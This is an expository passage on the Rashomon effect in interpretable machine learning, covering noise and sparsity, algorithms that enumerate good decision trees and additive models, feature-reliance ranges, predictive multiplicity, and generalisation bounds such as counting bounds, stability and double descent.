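The trees in the set got smaller as noise increased, but the set ended up smaller too. The penalty on leaves probably explains much of this. If the best score is 0.4, the tolerance is 0.02, and the penalty for one extra leaf uses all of it unless the leaf also reduces the error. Noise makes such reductions smaller, while the penalty per leaf stays the same. So whether noise produces more good models depends on how one defines a good model.

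### What happens as data accumulate

Parikh sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect into three kinds. The statistical causes are finite samples and noise. With n cases, an analyst cannot reliably separate models whose population losses differ by less than roughly √(d/n), where d measures how flexible the model class is. For d = 10, that is about ten percentage points with 1,000 cases and one with 100,000, so more data reduces this kind of multiplicity.

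Structural causes persist even when more rows of data are added. The loss may have several equally low minima, or the data may lack a variable that would show which model is right. If a lender does not record job losses, the defaults they cause look like noise, which the lender can reduce only by recording new variables. Procedural causes come from the algorithm's limits or the analyst's choices. For example, training may end at a different model from each starting point, or the analyst may restrict the model class. Better algorithms or wider classes can reduce these causes. Parikh discusses the noise path under statistical causes, but the analyst's decision to restrict the class is procedural. This restriction can create many near-ties if it excludes the true model, or remove them if it keeps the true model and excludes poor ones.

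Parikh also writes that statistical multiplicity vanishes with infinite data. The uncertainty about which model is best does vanish, but a Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance ε does not shrink to one model, because every model within ε of the best in the population stays in the set.

The case for simple models weakens in very large samples, because part of it depends on overfitting. Suppose a complex model could reach 10% error on clean labels and a simple one 20%. With 20% noise and unlimited data, they would reach 26% and 32%. With 1,000 cases, the complex model may overfit so badly that the simple one does better. With a million cases, the bound drops from 9.6 points to 0.3, and the complex model can achieve its six-point lead. Noise cuts that lead from ten points to six however large the sample, but six is still far more than a typical tolerance. In large samples, then, noise makes a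 simple model good enough only if it was nearly good enough without noise. The experiments don't show how often this happens, since the largest data set had 10,459 cases in the 2023 paper and 20,560 in the 2024 one.

### Where the input fixes the label

Defenders of simple models accept that complex ones can do better on problems where the input determines the label. Rudin counts language and images among these problems, and says that very complex neural networks dominate both. On many noisy problems, she argues, such networks have made no progress "because they can't". Language fits this division poorly, because many words can follow the same text, yet large networks predict the next word much better than small models.

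Rudin and colleagues expect a tiny Rashomon set when the target is a complicated function without noise. This happens in practice when someone explains a black box by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. The black box always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no noise to mask the simpler model's mistakes. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity when explaining a black box, but not when training a simple model on the original, noisy outcomes.

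Some functions are so complicated that, even with noisy labels, no small tree performs nearly as well as the best one. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features, every combination is equally common, and the label is "yes" when an odd number of the features are "yes". A leaf reached without checking all ten features is wrong half the time. To come within one point of perfect accuracy, a tree needs more than 1,000 of a possible 1,024 leaves. If we flip 20% of the labels, a tree within one point of the best still needs about 990 leaves, and every tree of depth nine or less still has 50% error.

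Noise is not necessary for a large Rashomon set either. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its labels are not noisy, and almost any method does well because the classes are so far apart.

The kind of noise also matters. Semenova and colleagues cite reports of 8% to 38.5% label noise in real data sets, but several of those reports concern image classification, where noise usually means that someone recorded the wrong label. If a photograph of a chair is labelled "table", a model that predicts "chair" is right, but the test counts it as an error. Such noise shrinks the measured difference between two models, but not the difference in how often they classify chairs correctly. When the outcome itself is random, as with loan defaults, the difference in useful accuracy shrinks too.

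### Judging in advance whether a simple model will do

Semenova (2024), in *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, a doctoral dissertation, proposes the Rashomon ratio as a way to check whether a simple model might exist before searching for one. Estimating the ratio can itself take a lot of work, and Boner and colleagues try to infer simplicity from the noise level instead. Suppose an algorithm minimises the error rate plus λ times a model's size. They prove that flipping labels with probability ρ has the same effect, on average over the random flips, as keeping the clean labels and raising the penalty to

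λ/(1 − 2ρ).

By the formula for e_ρ, noise multiplies every difference in error by 1 − 2ρ but does not change the penalty, so dividing by 1 − 2ρ gives the result. With a penalty of one point per leaf, a leaf must reduce the clean error by 1.67 points to be worth keeping at 20% noise, and by 2.5 points at 30%. The best model under noise is therefore never larger than the best one without it, apart from ties.

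Their experiments with optimised trees agreed with this prediction. As they flipped up to 30% of the labels, the trees lost leaves, but accuracy on test cases with the original labels stayed very stable, so the lost leaves had evidently contributed little. Noise also narrowed the gap between weak features and the best one. Across nine recidivism and finance data sets, flipping 15% of the labels raised the number of features that were nearly as informative as the best one from 15 to 27, out of 109. They had first removed features that were clearly more predictive than the rest, because a dominant feature can stay ahead despite the noise.

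The result depends on the penalty, and an analyst with more data will usually choose a smaller one. Without a penalty, uniform noise does not change which model is best in the population. The formula compares noisy data with a cleaner version the analyst does not have, so it does not give the number of leaves to expect. An error rate of 27% could come entirely from noise, or partly from a pattern the model has missed. According to the paper, the theorem covers uniform noise, and in small samples a single noisy data set may behave differently from the average.

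In *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, a talk on this work, Rudin goes further and says that in many cases adding complexity "simply cannot work". The theorem does not establish this, as the example with ten features shows, but there is direct evidence for particular data sets. Boner and colleagues' conference slides list the sizes of sparse trees that match black-box accuracy on eight recidivism and credit data sets. The smallest tree has four leaves, on German credit data, and the largest has ten, on recidivism data from the US National Institute of Justice.

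Rudin and colleagues say that the type of data and the level of noise can indicate whether a simple model is likely to be accurate enough. In practice they are more cautious, and recommend training black boxes first to get a baseline, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods. They would allow black boxes where the model is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason for its output, or where there is no practical way to build an interpretable one.

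## Computing the set of good models and choosing from it

When an analyst finds a readable model that performs as well as a black box, an expert who reads it often finds flaws. Correcting each flaw means setting up a new optimisation problem and training again, which Rudin and colleagues call the interaction bottleneck. They propose computing all the good models in a readable class once and letting people choose among them. The resulting set shows how much choice the class offers, but the analyst still needs a black-box baseline to compare the models with.

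### Listing every good tree

TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list every good sparse decision tree, comes from Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. It accepts only yes-or-no features, so an analyst first has to turn age into questions such as "under 23?". It scores a tree t by

Obj(t) = share of training cases that t gets wrong + λ × number of leaves,

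and keeps every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. Here ε is a proportion of the best score and not a fixed number of points. If the best score is 0.30, a relative tolerance of 10% puts the cut-off at 0.33.

There are too many possible trees to try them all. With 20 features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four, according to a count cited in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026). TreeFARMS therefore finds the best score with an existing algorithm, GOSDT, then grows trees from the root and drops any partial tree that cannot meet the cut-off however it is completed. Suppose a partial tree has five leaves, λ is 0.01, and the leaves that will not be split further already misclassify 29% of all cases. Even if the other leaves made no mistakes, the score would be 0.34. Further splits only add leaves, so if the cut-off is below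 0.34, the algorithm can discard this tree and every tree that would grow from it.

Records with identical features but different outcomes make the bound tighter. If ten borrowers have the same features and three of them defaulted, every tree gets at least three wrong, and the algorithm can count those errors in advance. The algorithm also doesn't split a partial tree whose lower bound is within λ of the cut-off, because a split adds at least one leaf and the penalty for that leaf would take the tree past the cut-off. None of these rules can remove a good tree, so the final list is complete.

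The list would often be too long to store tree by tree, so TreeFARMS groups subtrees that handle the same cases and have the same score. In a small example from the paper, the first split sends five cases to each side. There are five candidate subtrees on the left, with scores of 0.30, 0.20 or 0.10, and three on the right, with scores of 0.20 or 0.10. The algorithm checks the six possible sums of scores instead of all 15 pairs of subtrees. Only 0.30 + 0.20 exceeds the cut-off of 0.40, and the other five sums represent 14 trees. Each group also stores a count of its trees, so an analyst can draw trees at random with equal probability without writing out the whole set.

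Ordinary methods find very little of the Rashomon set. On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples trees produced 488 distinct ones. Random forests, CART and repeated runs of GOSDT on parts of the data produced about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods fell outside the set.

### How large the sets are

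Multiplying the running times that Xin and colleagues report by the number of trees found per second gives these set sizes:

| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no features | λ | Relative tolerance | Good trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive Restaurant | 1,417 | 15 | 0.01 | 10% | 440 million |
| Monk2 | 169 | 11 | 0.01 | 10% | 106 million |
| Bar | 1,913 | 15 | 0.01 | 10% | 5.1 million |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 0.01 | 10% | 265,000 |
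| FICO credit data | 10,459 | 17 | 0.01 | 10% | 81,000 |
| Car Evaluation | 1,728 | 15 | 0.005 | 10% | 21,000 |
| Congressional Voting | 435 | 32 | 0.01 | 15% | 1 |

The voting data had one of the larger Rashomon ratios in Semenova and colleagues' measurements, but here the set contains only one model. A relative tolerance is small when the best score is low. If the best tree has two leaves and 4% error, its score is 0.06, and 15% of that is 0.009, which is less than the 0.01 penalty for one more leaf.

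Published tree counts for COMPAS range from about a thousand to a trillion. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a display of the 1,365 best trees from *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) but don't give the settings. That number is consistent with Parikh's citation of more than 1,000 trees within 1% of the optimum. The timings above imply 265,000 trees at a tolerance of 10%. Xin and colleagues report 10¹² trees with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%.

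The gap is less strange once the tolerance is converted into leaves. Suppose the best tree has four leaves and is wrong 33% of the time:

- With λ = 0.01, its score is 0.37. A tolerance of 1% leaves 0.0037 to spare, so every extra leaf has to earn most of its cost by reducing errors.
- With the same λ and a tolerance of 10%, there is 0.037 to spare, enough for three leaves that do nothing useful.
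- With λ = 0.005, the score is 0.35. A tolerance of 15% leaves 0.0525, which pays for ten useless leaves.

There are a great many ways to add ten leaves to a tree, but a depth limit removes most of them, since a tree of depth three has at most eight leaves. The number of possible trees also depends on how the features are coded. Heile and colleagues use a version of COMPAS with 44 yes-or-no features, while Xin and colleagues use one with 12.

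Counts that look alike can also cover different model classes. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1,248 good trees for COMPAS, but counts only trees in which leaves nearer the root have higher risk. All these figures also count different structures separately, even when their predictions are identical. For example, a tree that predicts rearrest only for people who are under 23 and have more than three prior offences can test either condition first, and the count includes both versions.

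### Faster searches

TreeFARMS needs a tolerance in advance, and a bad guess can return only a few trees or billions of them. The algorithm in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) lists the trees from best to worst, so an analyst can stop after, say, the first thousand. It keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split. The best tree for a given split joins the best left subtree to the best right one. The next candidates replace one of the two with the next best subtree on its side, and the algorithm works out further subtrees only when it needs them. For trees of depth two, it computes errors faster by using counts of how often pairs of features occur together.

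Arslan and colleagues found that SORTeD ran up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS on 30 data sets, with about a tenth of the memory. In Heile and colleagues' main comparison of 24 data sets, SORTeD finished on 22 within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory, while TreeFARMS finished on only four. But the advantage depends on the data, since TreeFARMS was faster than SORTeD on three of those four, including one with 1.2 million taxi records.

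Two further algorithms do not guarantee finding every good tree. RESPLIT, from *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), searches for good upper parts of trees and calls TreeFARMS only for the shallow subtrees below them. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, evaluates each split by quickly building a decent tree on either side of it, and drops the split if the two trees together exceed the cut-off. It can therefore miss a good tree when the quick trees are worse than the best possible ones. Where the full set was available for comparison, PRAXIS found an average of more than 98% of the trees on every data set. On COMPAS, with λ = 0.02, a tolerance of 3% and depth five, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds, SORTeD 7 seconds and TreeFARMS 65 seconds. On a data set about customers leaving a company, with 472 features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTeD more than 34 hours.

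Speed matters for the second of the four claims, that a learner can find a simple, accurate model in reasonable time. Finding the best sparse tree is still NP-hard, but it is now practical on dozens of ordinary tabular data sets if the trees are shallow and the features are yes-or-no.

Those conditions can reduce accuracy. Babbar and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from a balanced sample of hospital records. Their best falling tree got 71% of test cases right. Boosted trees, a black-box model, got 73% from the same yes-or-no features and 78% from the original measurements. The falling tree came close to the black box only when both used the yes-or-no features, which lowered the black box's accuracy by five points.

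### Additive models

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides each feature into bins and gives each bin one coefficient, so each feature's curve is a staircase. The loss L combines the logistic loss, which is largest for confident mistakes, with penalties for large coefficients and for each step in a staircase. The coefficients can take any real value, so the set of good models is infinite and no algorithm can list it.

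Once the positions of the steps are fixed, however, the loss is shaped like a bowl. Let w* be the best coefficients and H the matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around them. Near w*,

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*).

If a good model is one whose loss is at most θ, the good models then fill an ellipsoid:

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − L(w*)).

The ellipsoid is long in directions where changes to the coefficients hardly affect the loss, and short where they affect it strongly. The formula is exact for ridge regression but only approximate for the logistic loss, where Zhong and colleagues use it as a first guess. They then adjust the centre and shape to make the ellipsoid as large as possible, while heavily penalising any model sampled from it whose loss is above θ. On four data sets, including COMPAS and the FICO credit data, the adjusted ellipsoid contained a larger share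 of good models than the first guess at the same volume, though the difference shrank as the tolerance grew.

This fitting took between 300 and 1,100 seconds, but finding the good models that lack a particular step then takes under a thousandth of a second. Removing a step means giving two neighbouring bins the same coefficient. The models that satisfy this condition form a flat slice through the ellipsoid, which is itself an ellipsoid and can be calculated with a formula. If the slice is empty, the approximation contains no good model without that step. An analyst can therefore check whether a particular simplification makes the model too much worse, which cannot be determined from the Rashomon ratio.

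### What an analyst can do with the set

Once the trees are listed, a program can meet most requests by checking each tree in turn. A court that objects to using sex as a feature, for example, can ask for any COMPAS trees that don't use it. The program can also rank the trees by their results on a stress test or, as Xin and colleagues did, by their scores after removing 1% of the cases. Wang and colleagues' TimberTrek displays the trees grouped by their decision paths and filters them by accuracy, size and the features they use.

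The set for one measure of performance can also contain the set for another if its cut-off is wide enough. Xin and colleagues prove how far to widen the cut-off on accuracy to include every tree with good balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. On one data set where one class was much more common, the best tree by the original score was a single leaf that predicted the same class for every case, while the tree with the best balanced accuracy had six leaves.

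For additive models, finding a good model that meets a user's request is a small optimisation problem. In data on 768 women tested for diabetes, the curve for blood pressure had a jump at a reading of about 60. Zhong and colleagues took 0.04 seconds to find a good model whose curve never rises. They also imitated two users who flattened the jump by hand in different ways. Both edits produced models outside the set, and the nearest good models kept a small step. A doctor can see from this that removing the jump in either of those ways would reduce accuracy by more than the tolerance allows.

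Sampling from the set can also show whether a dip or jump in a curve is worth explaining. In intensive-care data, the curve for a measure of lung function dipped sharply at around 330. Of 10,000 good models drawn at random, 7,012 had the dip, but some of the others jumped upwards there. The bin at that point held about three of the 24,508 patients (0.012%).

Analysts often want a choice of models so that they can pick a fair one. Arslan and colleagues took the ten million most accurate trees on a data set and measured how much the share of positive cases each tree detects differs between two groups. Plotting this difference against accuracy shows the fairest tree available at each level of accuracy. However, the fairest of ten million trees may look fair partly by chance. If one group has 1,000 positive cases, the standard bound for a finite class allows the chosen tree's measured detection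 rate to be off by about ten percentage points. The analyst should therefore check the chosen tree on cases that were not used to choose it.

A tree picked from a list compiled for accuracy may also be less fair or robust than one trained for that property from the start. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* (Hsu, Cao, Semenova and Zhong, 2026) makes this comparison for single trees. Babbar and colleagues summarise it as showing that the sets contain models that do well on fairness, robustness and privacy. Such models could still do clearly worse than models optimised directly for those properties. Hsu and colleagues' separate study of the set's double-edged nature combines several trees from the set. It found a trade-off between robustness and privacy, although certain selections did well on both for some data sets, such as those on bank marketing and diabetes.

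### Which variables matter

The FICO loan data show why one good model can be a poor guide to the variables. Rudin and colleagues measured reliance by scrambling a feature among the borrowers and dividing the new loss by the old one, so 1.00 means that the model does not need the feature:

| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk score | Credit inquiries in last six months | Revolving credit in use |
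|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The accuracies vary by more than two percentage points between test folds, so the differences in accuracy between models mean little. The differences in reliance are far larger than their standard errors, which are at most 0.02. A bank that had trained only the logistic regression might tell applicants that their use of revolving credit matters most, but the two-layer model is at least as accurate and would predict just as well with that column scrambled. The features probably overlap, since people who have drawn most of their credit tend to have worse risk scores too, and each model can get the same information from different features.

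In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed a remedy called model class reliance, the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all the good models in a class. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature, and if the highest is close to 1, none does. If the range runs from 1 to well above it, some good models rely on the feature and others may not.

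TreeFARMS was the first method to compute this range exactly for sparse trees. Xin and colleagues used it with λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 5%. On the Bar data, a survey about accepting bar coupons, two features recording how often a person visits bars were the most important at both ends of the range. On COMPAS, features based on prior offences had high upper ends, which shows only that some good trees depend on them heavily. Zhong and colleagues found that glucose was important in the diabetes data even in the additive model that relied on it least.

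A range computed for one model class does not apply to another, because a feature that every good tree must use may be unnecessary in an additive model. The four models in the table come from four different classes.

Ranking features may not require listing the whole set. Arslan and colleagues ranked the features in 29 data sets by how much leaving each one out worsened the scores of the best trees. They compared rankings from the best tree alone, the best 100 and the best 10,000. The top five features from 100 trees nearly matched those from 10,000 on 26 data sets, while those from the single best tree did so on 19. The full rankings agreed less often, with 100 trees closely matching 10,000 on 17 data sets and the single best tree doing so on only five.

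### Different answers for the same person

Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, Calmon and Ustun compare the most accurate classifier, f*, with its competitors in the Rashomon set. They use two measures, which *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) also adopts:

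- **Ambiguity** is the share of people for whom at least one competitor gives a different answer from f*.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of people whose answers would change if a single competitor replaced f*.

If three competing models each change the predictions for a different 5% of people, the discrepancy is 5% and the ambiguity is 15%. Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy.

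In one of their prediction problems, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier within 1% of the best that gave 17% of people a different answer. This is possible because two models can have similar error rates but be wrong about different people. If the best model is wrong about 30% of people, another model can correct its errors for 8% of people and make new errors for 9%.

A second criterion does not always settle the choice either. When Marx and colleagues ranked the competing models by a secondary objective, 102 of them were within 1% of the best on that objective too.

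*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the analysis to models that predict probabilities. For each person, it computes the lowest and highest risk that any competing model assigns. These ranges were often wide in problems from medicine, lending and criminal justice. How much the models disagreed depended on whether "competing" meant having a nearly optimal loss, ranking cases nearly optimally, or giving probabilities that match observed frequencies.

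These studies search for the competitor that disagrees most, which may be an unusual model. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined a risk assessment system used for more than 15 years and built interpretable models that predicted better than it did. Many models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups had different coefficients, yet their predictions for individual inmates agreed much more often than they would in the worst case. Both findings can hold because a set of good models can contain a very different model while most of its members give nearly the same predictions.

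For the remaining disagreements, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the good models assigns, so that nobody gets a high score merely because an analyst picked one model over another. But this score is never higher than the one any single model in the set would give, so if the threshold stays the same, the rule will miss at least as many people who go on to reoffend as any of those models would.

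## Sparsity and accuracy on new data from the same source

The usual argument that sparser models do better on new data starts from the number of models an algorithm can choose from. Semenova and colleagues' guarantee for a simple model class relies on a bound that depends on this number.

### Counting the models

Take a single model h that an analyst chose before seeing the data. Its training error L(h) is an average over m independent cases, so it is probably close to its population error T(h). For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says how close:

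P( |T(h) − L(h)| > t ) ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

An algorithm picks its model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every model in the class H at once. The probability that at least one of the |H| models is off by more than t is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|H|e^(−2mt²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for t gives the counting bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H has a generalisation gap of at most

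√[ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ].

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no features and 10,000 training cases, δ is 0.05, and H contains every rule that uses k of the features. The k features have 2^k combinations of values, and a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each combination, so each choice of k features gives 2^(2^k) rules.

| Features used (k) | ln(choices of features) | ln(rules per choice) | Bound on the gap |
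|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.1 | 22.2 | 4.7 points |
| 7 | 23.5 | 88.7 | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 30.5 | 709.8 | 19.3 points |
| 13 | 36.5 | 5,678 | 53 points |

For a single model fixed in advance, the bound is 1.4 points. Most of the increase from five features to ten comes from the number of possible rules, not from searching for the right features. The bound therefore depends on which rules are allowed as well as on the number of features. If the analyst allows only rules that predict "yes" when all ten features have particular values, the bound for ten features drops to 4.5 points, slightly below the bound for arbitrary rules on five.

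The analyst must fix the list of classes in advance but can use the data to choose among them. Dividing δ equally among the 100 possible values of k raises the five-feature bound only from 4.7 to 4.9 points.

### What the bound leaves out

A smaller class has a tighter bound on the gap between training and population error, but it may contain only worse models. The population error of the model with the lowest training error exceeds that of the best model in its class by at most twice the bound. Suppose the best five-feature rule is wrong on 30% of the population and the best ten-feature rule on 20%. With 10,000 cases, the guaranteed maximum error is 39.4% for five features and 58.6% for ten, so the smaller class looks safer. With a million cases, the maximums are 30.9% and 23.9%, and the larger class is better.

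Even with 10,000 cases, the ten-feature rule might do better in practice, because both figures are worst cases.

### VC dimension and the price of searching

Counting the models in a class does not work directly when the class is infinite, as with linear rules that have real-valued coefficients, so learning theorists use the VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that approve everyone above some income have a VC dimension of one, because they can approve or reject any single applicant but cannot approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer. Linear rules on n features have a VC dimension of n + 1.

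Aaronson and colleagues calculate how much this dimension grows when a learner also has to find out which k of n features to use. There are at most n^k lists of k features, and each list has its own class of rules. If the class for one list has VC dimension d, the combined class has a dimension of at most

4d + 10k ln n.

The k ln n term accounts for the search and grows slowly with the number of candidate features. In the counting example, going from 100 candidate features to 10,000 raises the five-feature bound from 4.7 to 5.8 points.

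The formula is loose when there are few features. For linear rules on five of 100 features it gives 254, which is more than the dimension of linear rules on all 100, 101. For five of 10,000 features it gives 485, compared with 10,001 for linear rules on all of them. The guarantee therefore improves most when there are many candidate features and only a few of them matter. Aaronson and colleagues also extend the guarantee to shifted data.

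### How much a tree reveals about its training data

Hsu and colleagues reach a similar bound for decision trees while studying privacy. They use mutual information, I(f; S), which measures how much the learned tree f reveals about its training set S. It is zero if the algorithm ignores the data. Their Theorem 4.1 covers trees with l leaves on n yes-or-no features:

I(f; S) = O(l log n).

The proof again relies on counting, since the information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible trees. A tree with l leaves has l − 1 splits, each with at most 2n options (a feature and a direction), and each leaf has two possible labels. The number of tree shapes grows at most exponentially with l. Multiplying the counts for shapes, splits and labels and taking the logarithm gives the result.

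*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) proves that, for the 0–1 loss, the generalisation gap averaged over random training sets is at most √[I(f; S) / 2m]. With 100 features and 10,000 cases, the count therefore limits the average gap to 4.6 percentage points for trees with seven leaves and 19 points for trees with 100 leaves.

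Hsu and colleagues say the mutual information increases roughly linearly with the number of leaves, but the theorem proves this only for an upper bound on it. Mutual information can be far below the logarithm of the class size because it also depends on the algorithm and the data, but a proof that counts trees does not use this fact. Hsu and colleagues also cite Xu and Raginsky to support the statement that sparse models often generalise better. However, Xu and Raginsky split the population error into the training error and the generalisation gap, and write that a learner generally cannot minimise both at once.

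### Sparse selection is unstable

Learning theory can also guarantee a small gap through uniform stability, which conflicts with sparsity. An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing any one case from any training set changes its loss on any possible new case by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the training set grows. For ridge regression, this amount falls in inverse proportion to the number of training cases, which is fast enough to guarantee a small gap. The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that the lasso has no useful uniform stability bound, however large the training set.

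Their proof duplicates every feature, but two features are enough to show why it works. Suppose two credit bureaus report the same number of missed payments for every borrower except Ann. One reports none for her and the other reports four. She repaid her loan in full. For the other borrowers, each missed payment adds about $500 to the lender's loss.

With Ann in the training data, the lasso puts all the weight on the bureau that reported zero and correctly predicts no loss for her. Without her, the two columns are identical, so the lasso could just as well put all the weight on the other bureau and predict a $2,000 loss for her. Adding more borrowers on whom the bureaus agree does not help. A tie-breaking rule does not help either, because swapping Ann's two figures recreates the problem for whichever bureau the rule selects.

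Ridge regression with a moderate penalty uses both features, splitting the weight between them. It wrongly predicts a loss of about $1,000 for Ann, whether or not she is in the training data.

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extended the result from the lasso to sparse algorithms in general. Hsu and colleagues still list stability as a benefit of a single sparse model. They support this with a theorem about penalties in kernel methods, but those penalties behave like the ridge penalty and do not generally select a few features.

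Sparse models can still generalise well despite this conflict, because uniform stability is sufficient but not necessary for a small gap. It also concerns the worst training set and the worst new case. Xu and colleagues (2008) also prove that the lasso is consistent, meaning that with a suitable penalty its error approaches that of the best linear rule as data accumulate. The counting bound also holds for every model in a finite class, whichever one the algorithm picks. The lender's two one-bureau models are both in the Rashomon set and differ only on Ann, so the instability mostly affects which good model the analyst gets.

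Forcing feature selection to be stable can make predictions worse. Stability selection repeats a method on many subsamples and keeps only the features it selects consistently. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that when several highly correlated features are proxies for one important hidden variable, the lasso typically picks one of them, but stability selection can drop them all. For example, if the lasso picks each of two such features in half the subsamples, neither passes a 60% threshold. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) recommends reporting several models instead and marking which features can replace one another. This shows the analyst, in effect, part of a Rashomon set.

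### Models that fit the training data perfectly

The counting bound is useless for large neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 versions, and with 10,000 cases the bound on its gap is over 3,000 percentage points. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the standard theorems cannot explain why such networks often predict well.

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and collaborators described a pattern called double descent. As a model class grows, test error first falls and then rises, as in the textbook account. The error peaks around the point where the model can just fit the training data perfectly, and it can fall again beyond that point.

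Linear regression shows how this can happen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls it one of the cleanest solvable examples. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of cases. When γ is above one, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares. For large samples and unrelated features of equal spread, outcome noise with variance σ² adds an error of

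σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1.

This is 9σ² at γ = 0.9, 10σ² at γ = 1.1 and σ² at γ = 2. Near γ = 1, the model has barely enough features to fit the noise, so it needs very large coefficients. With more features, it can spread the noise over many small coefficients that add little error on new cases.

Larger models are still not always better. At γ = 11, noise adds only 0.1σ², but the model recovers just one-eleventh of the signal, because it spreads the signal, like the noise, over too many features. A very large model can do better when the signal is concentrated in a few directions. According to *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), a survey of this research, the lowest test error can come from a model with far more parameters than cases, even one that fits noisy training data perfectly.

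A model that fits noisy training data perfectly has a large generalisation gap. If noise flips 20% of the yes-or-no outcomes at random, even the best possible model is wrong on 20% of new cases, so a model with no training errors has a gap of at least 20 points. It may still predict new cases better than a small tree with 26% training error and 28% test error, even though the tree's gap is only 2 points.

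*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) argues that double descent does not contradict the classical trade-off, because the two concern different settings. If new cases have the same inputs as the training cases and only the outcomes are new, every model that fits the training data perfectly has the same expected error, so there is no second descent. The second descent appears only when the inputs are new too, as they are for a lender's next applicants. The number of parameters is therefore not enough to tell which model will predict better for those applicants.

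### When the target is smooth

Sparsity can also reduce accuracy on new data when the function being learned is not sparse. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a network with one hidden layer. In the feature-learning regime, the initial weights are small and the neurons change a lot during training, so the output comes to depend on a limited number of distinct neurons. In the lazy regime, the initial weights are large, the neurons barely change, and the output combines many of them. "Sparse" here means having few distinct neurons, each of which may still respond to every input.

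They had the networks learn random functions on a sphere in d dimensions, without noise. The test error falls roughly as m^(−β), and a larger β means faster learning. If ν measures the smoothness of the target function, they find

β = min{d + 2, 2ν} / (d − 1) for feature learning, and

β = min{2d, 2ν} / (d − 1) for the standard form of lazy training.

For rough functions, feature learning and lazy training have the same exponent. For very smooth functions in five dimensions, the exponents are 1.75 and 2.5, so ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 56 with feature learning and about 316 with lazy training. Each neuron's response has a kink, and a sum of few neurons is less smooth than a blend of many. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations support it.

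On standard image data sets, fully connected networks also had lower test error in the lazy regime. Slight deformations of an image changed the feature-learning networks' outputs more, and Petrini and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for those networks' higher error. But feature learning does better when the target depends on only a few inputs or a few combinations of them, and it also helps modern image architectures.

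### Where sparsity pays

Sparsity can improve accuracy when the outcome depends on only a few of the available features. Suppose a regression has n = 1,000 features and m = 2,000 training cases, the outcome depends on k = 5 of the features, and the noise has variance σ². Ordinary least squares on all n features adds an error of σ²n/m, or 0.5σ², measured at the training inputs. The best regression on k features adds at most a constant times σ²k ln(n)/m, or about 0.017σ² times the constant.

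If the other 995 features instead matter slightly, so that leaving them out adds 0.02σ² to the error, the sparse model should still predict much better with 2,000 cases. With 100,000 cases, the full regression predicts better, because it adds only 0.01σ², while the error from the missing features does not shrink as data accumulate. Sparsity therefore helps when few features matter much and there are few cases for the number of features. Even then, plain least squares is a weak competitor, since a ridge penalty would reduce its error too.

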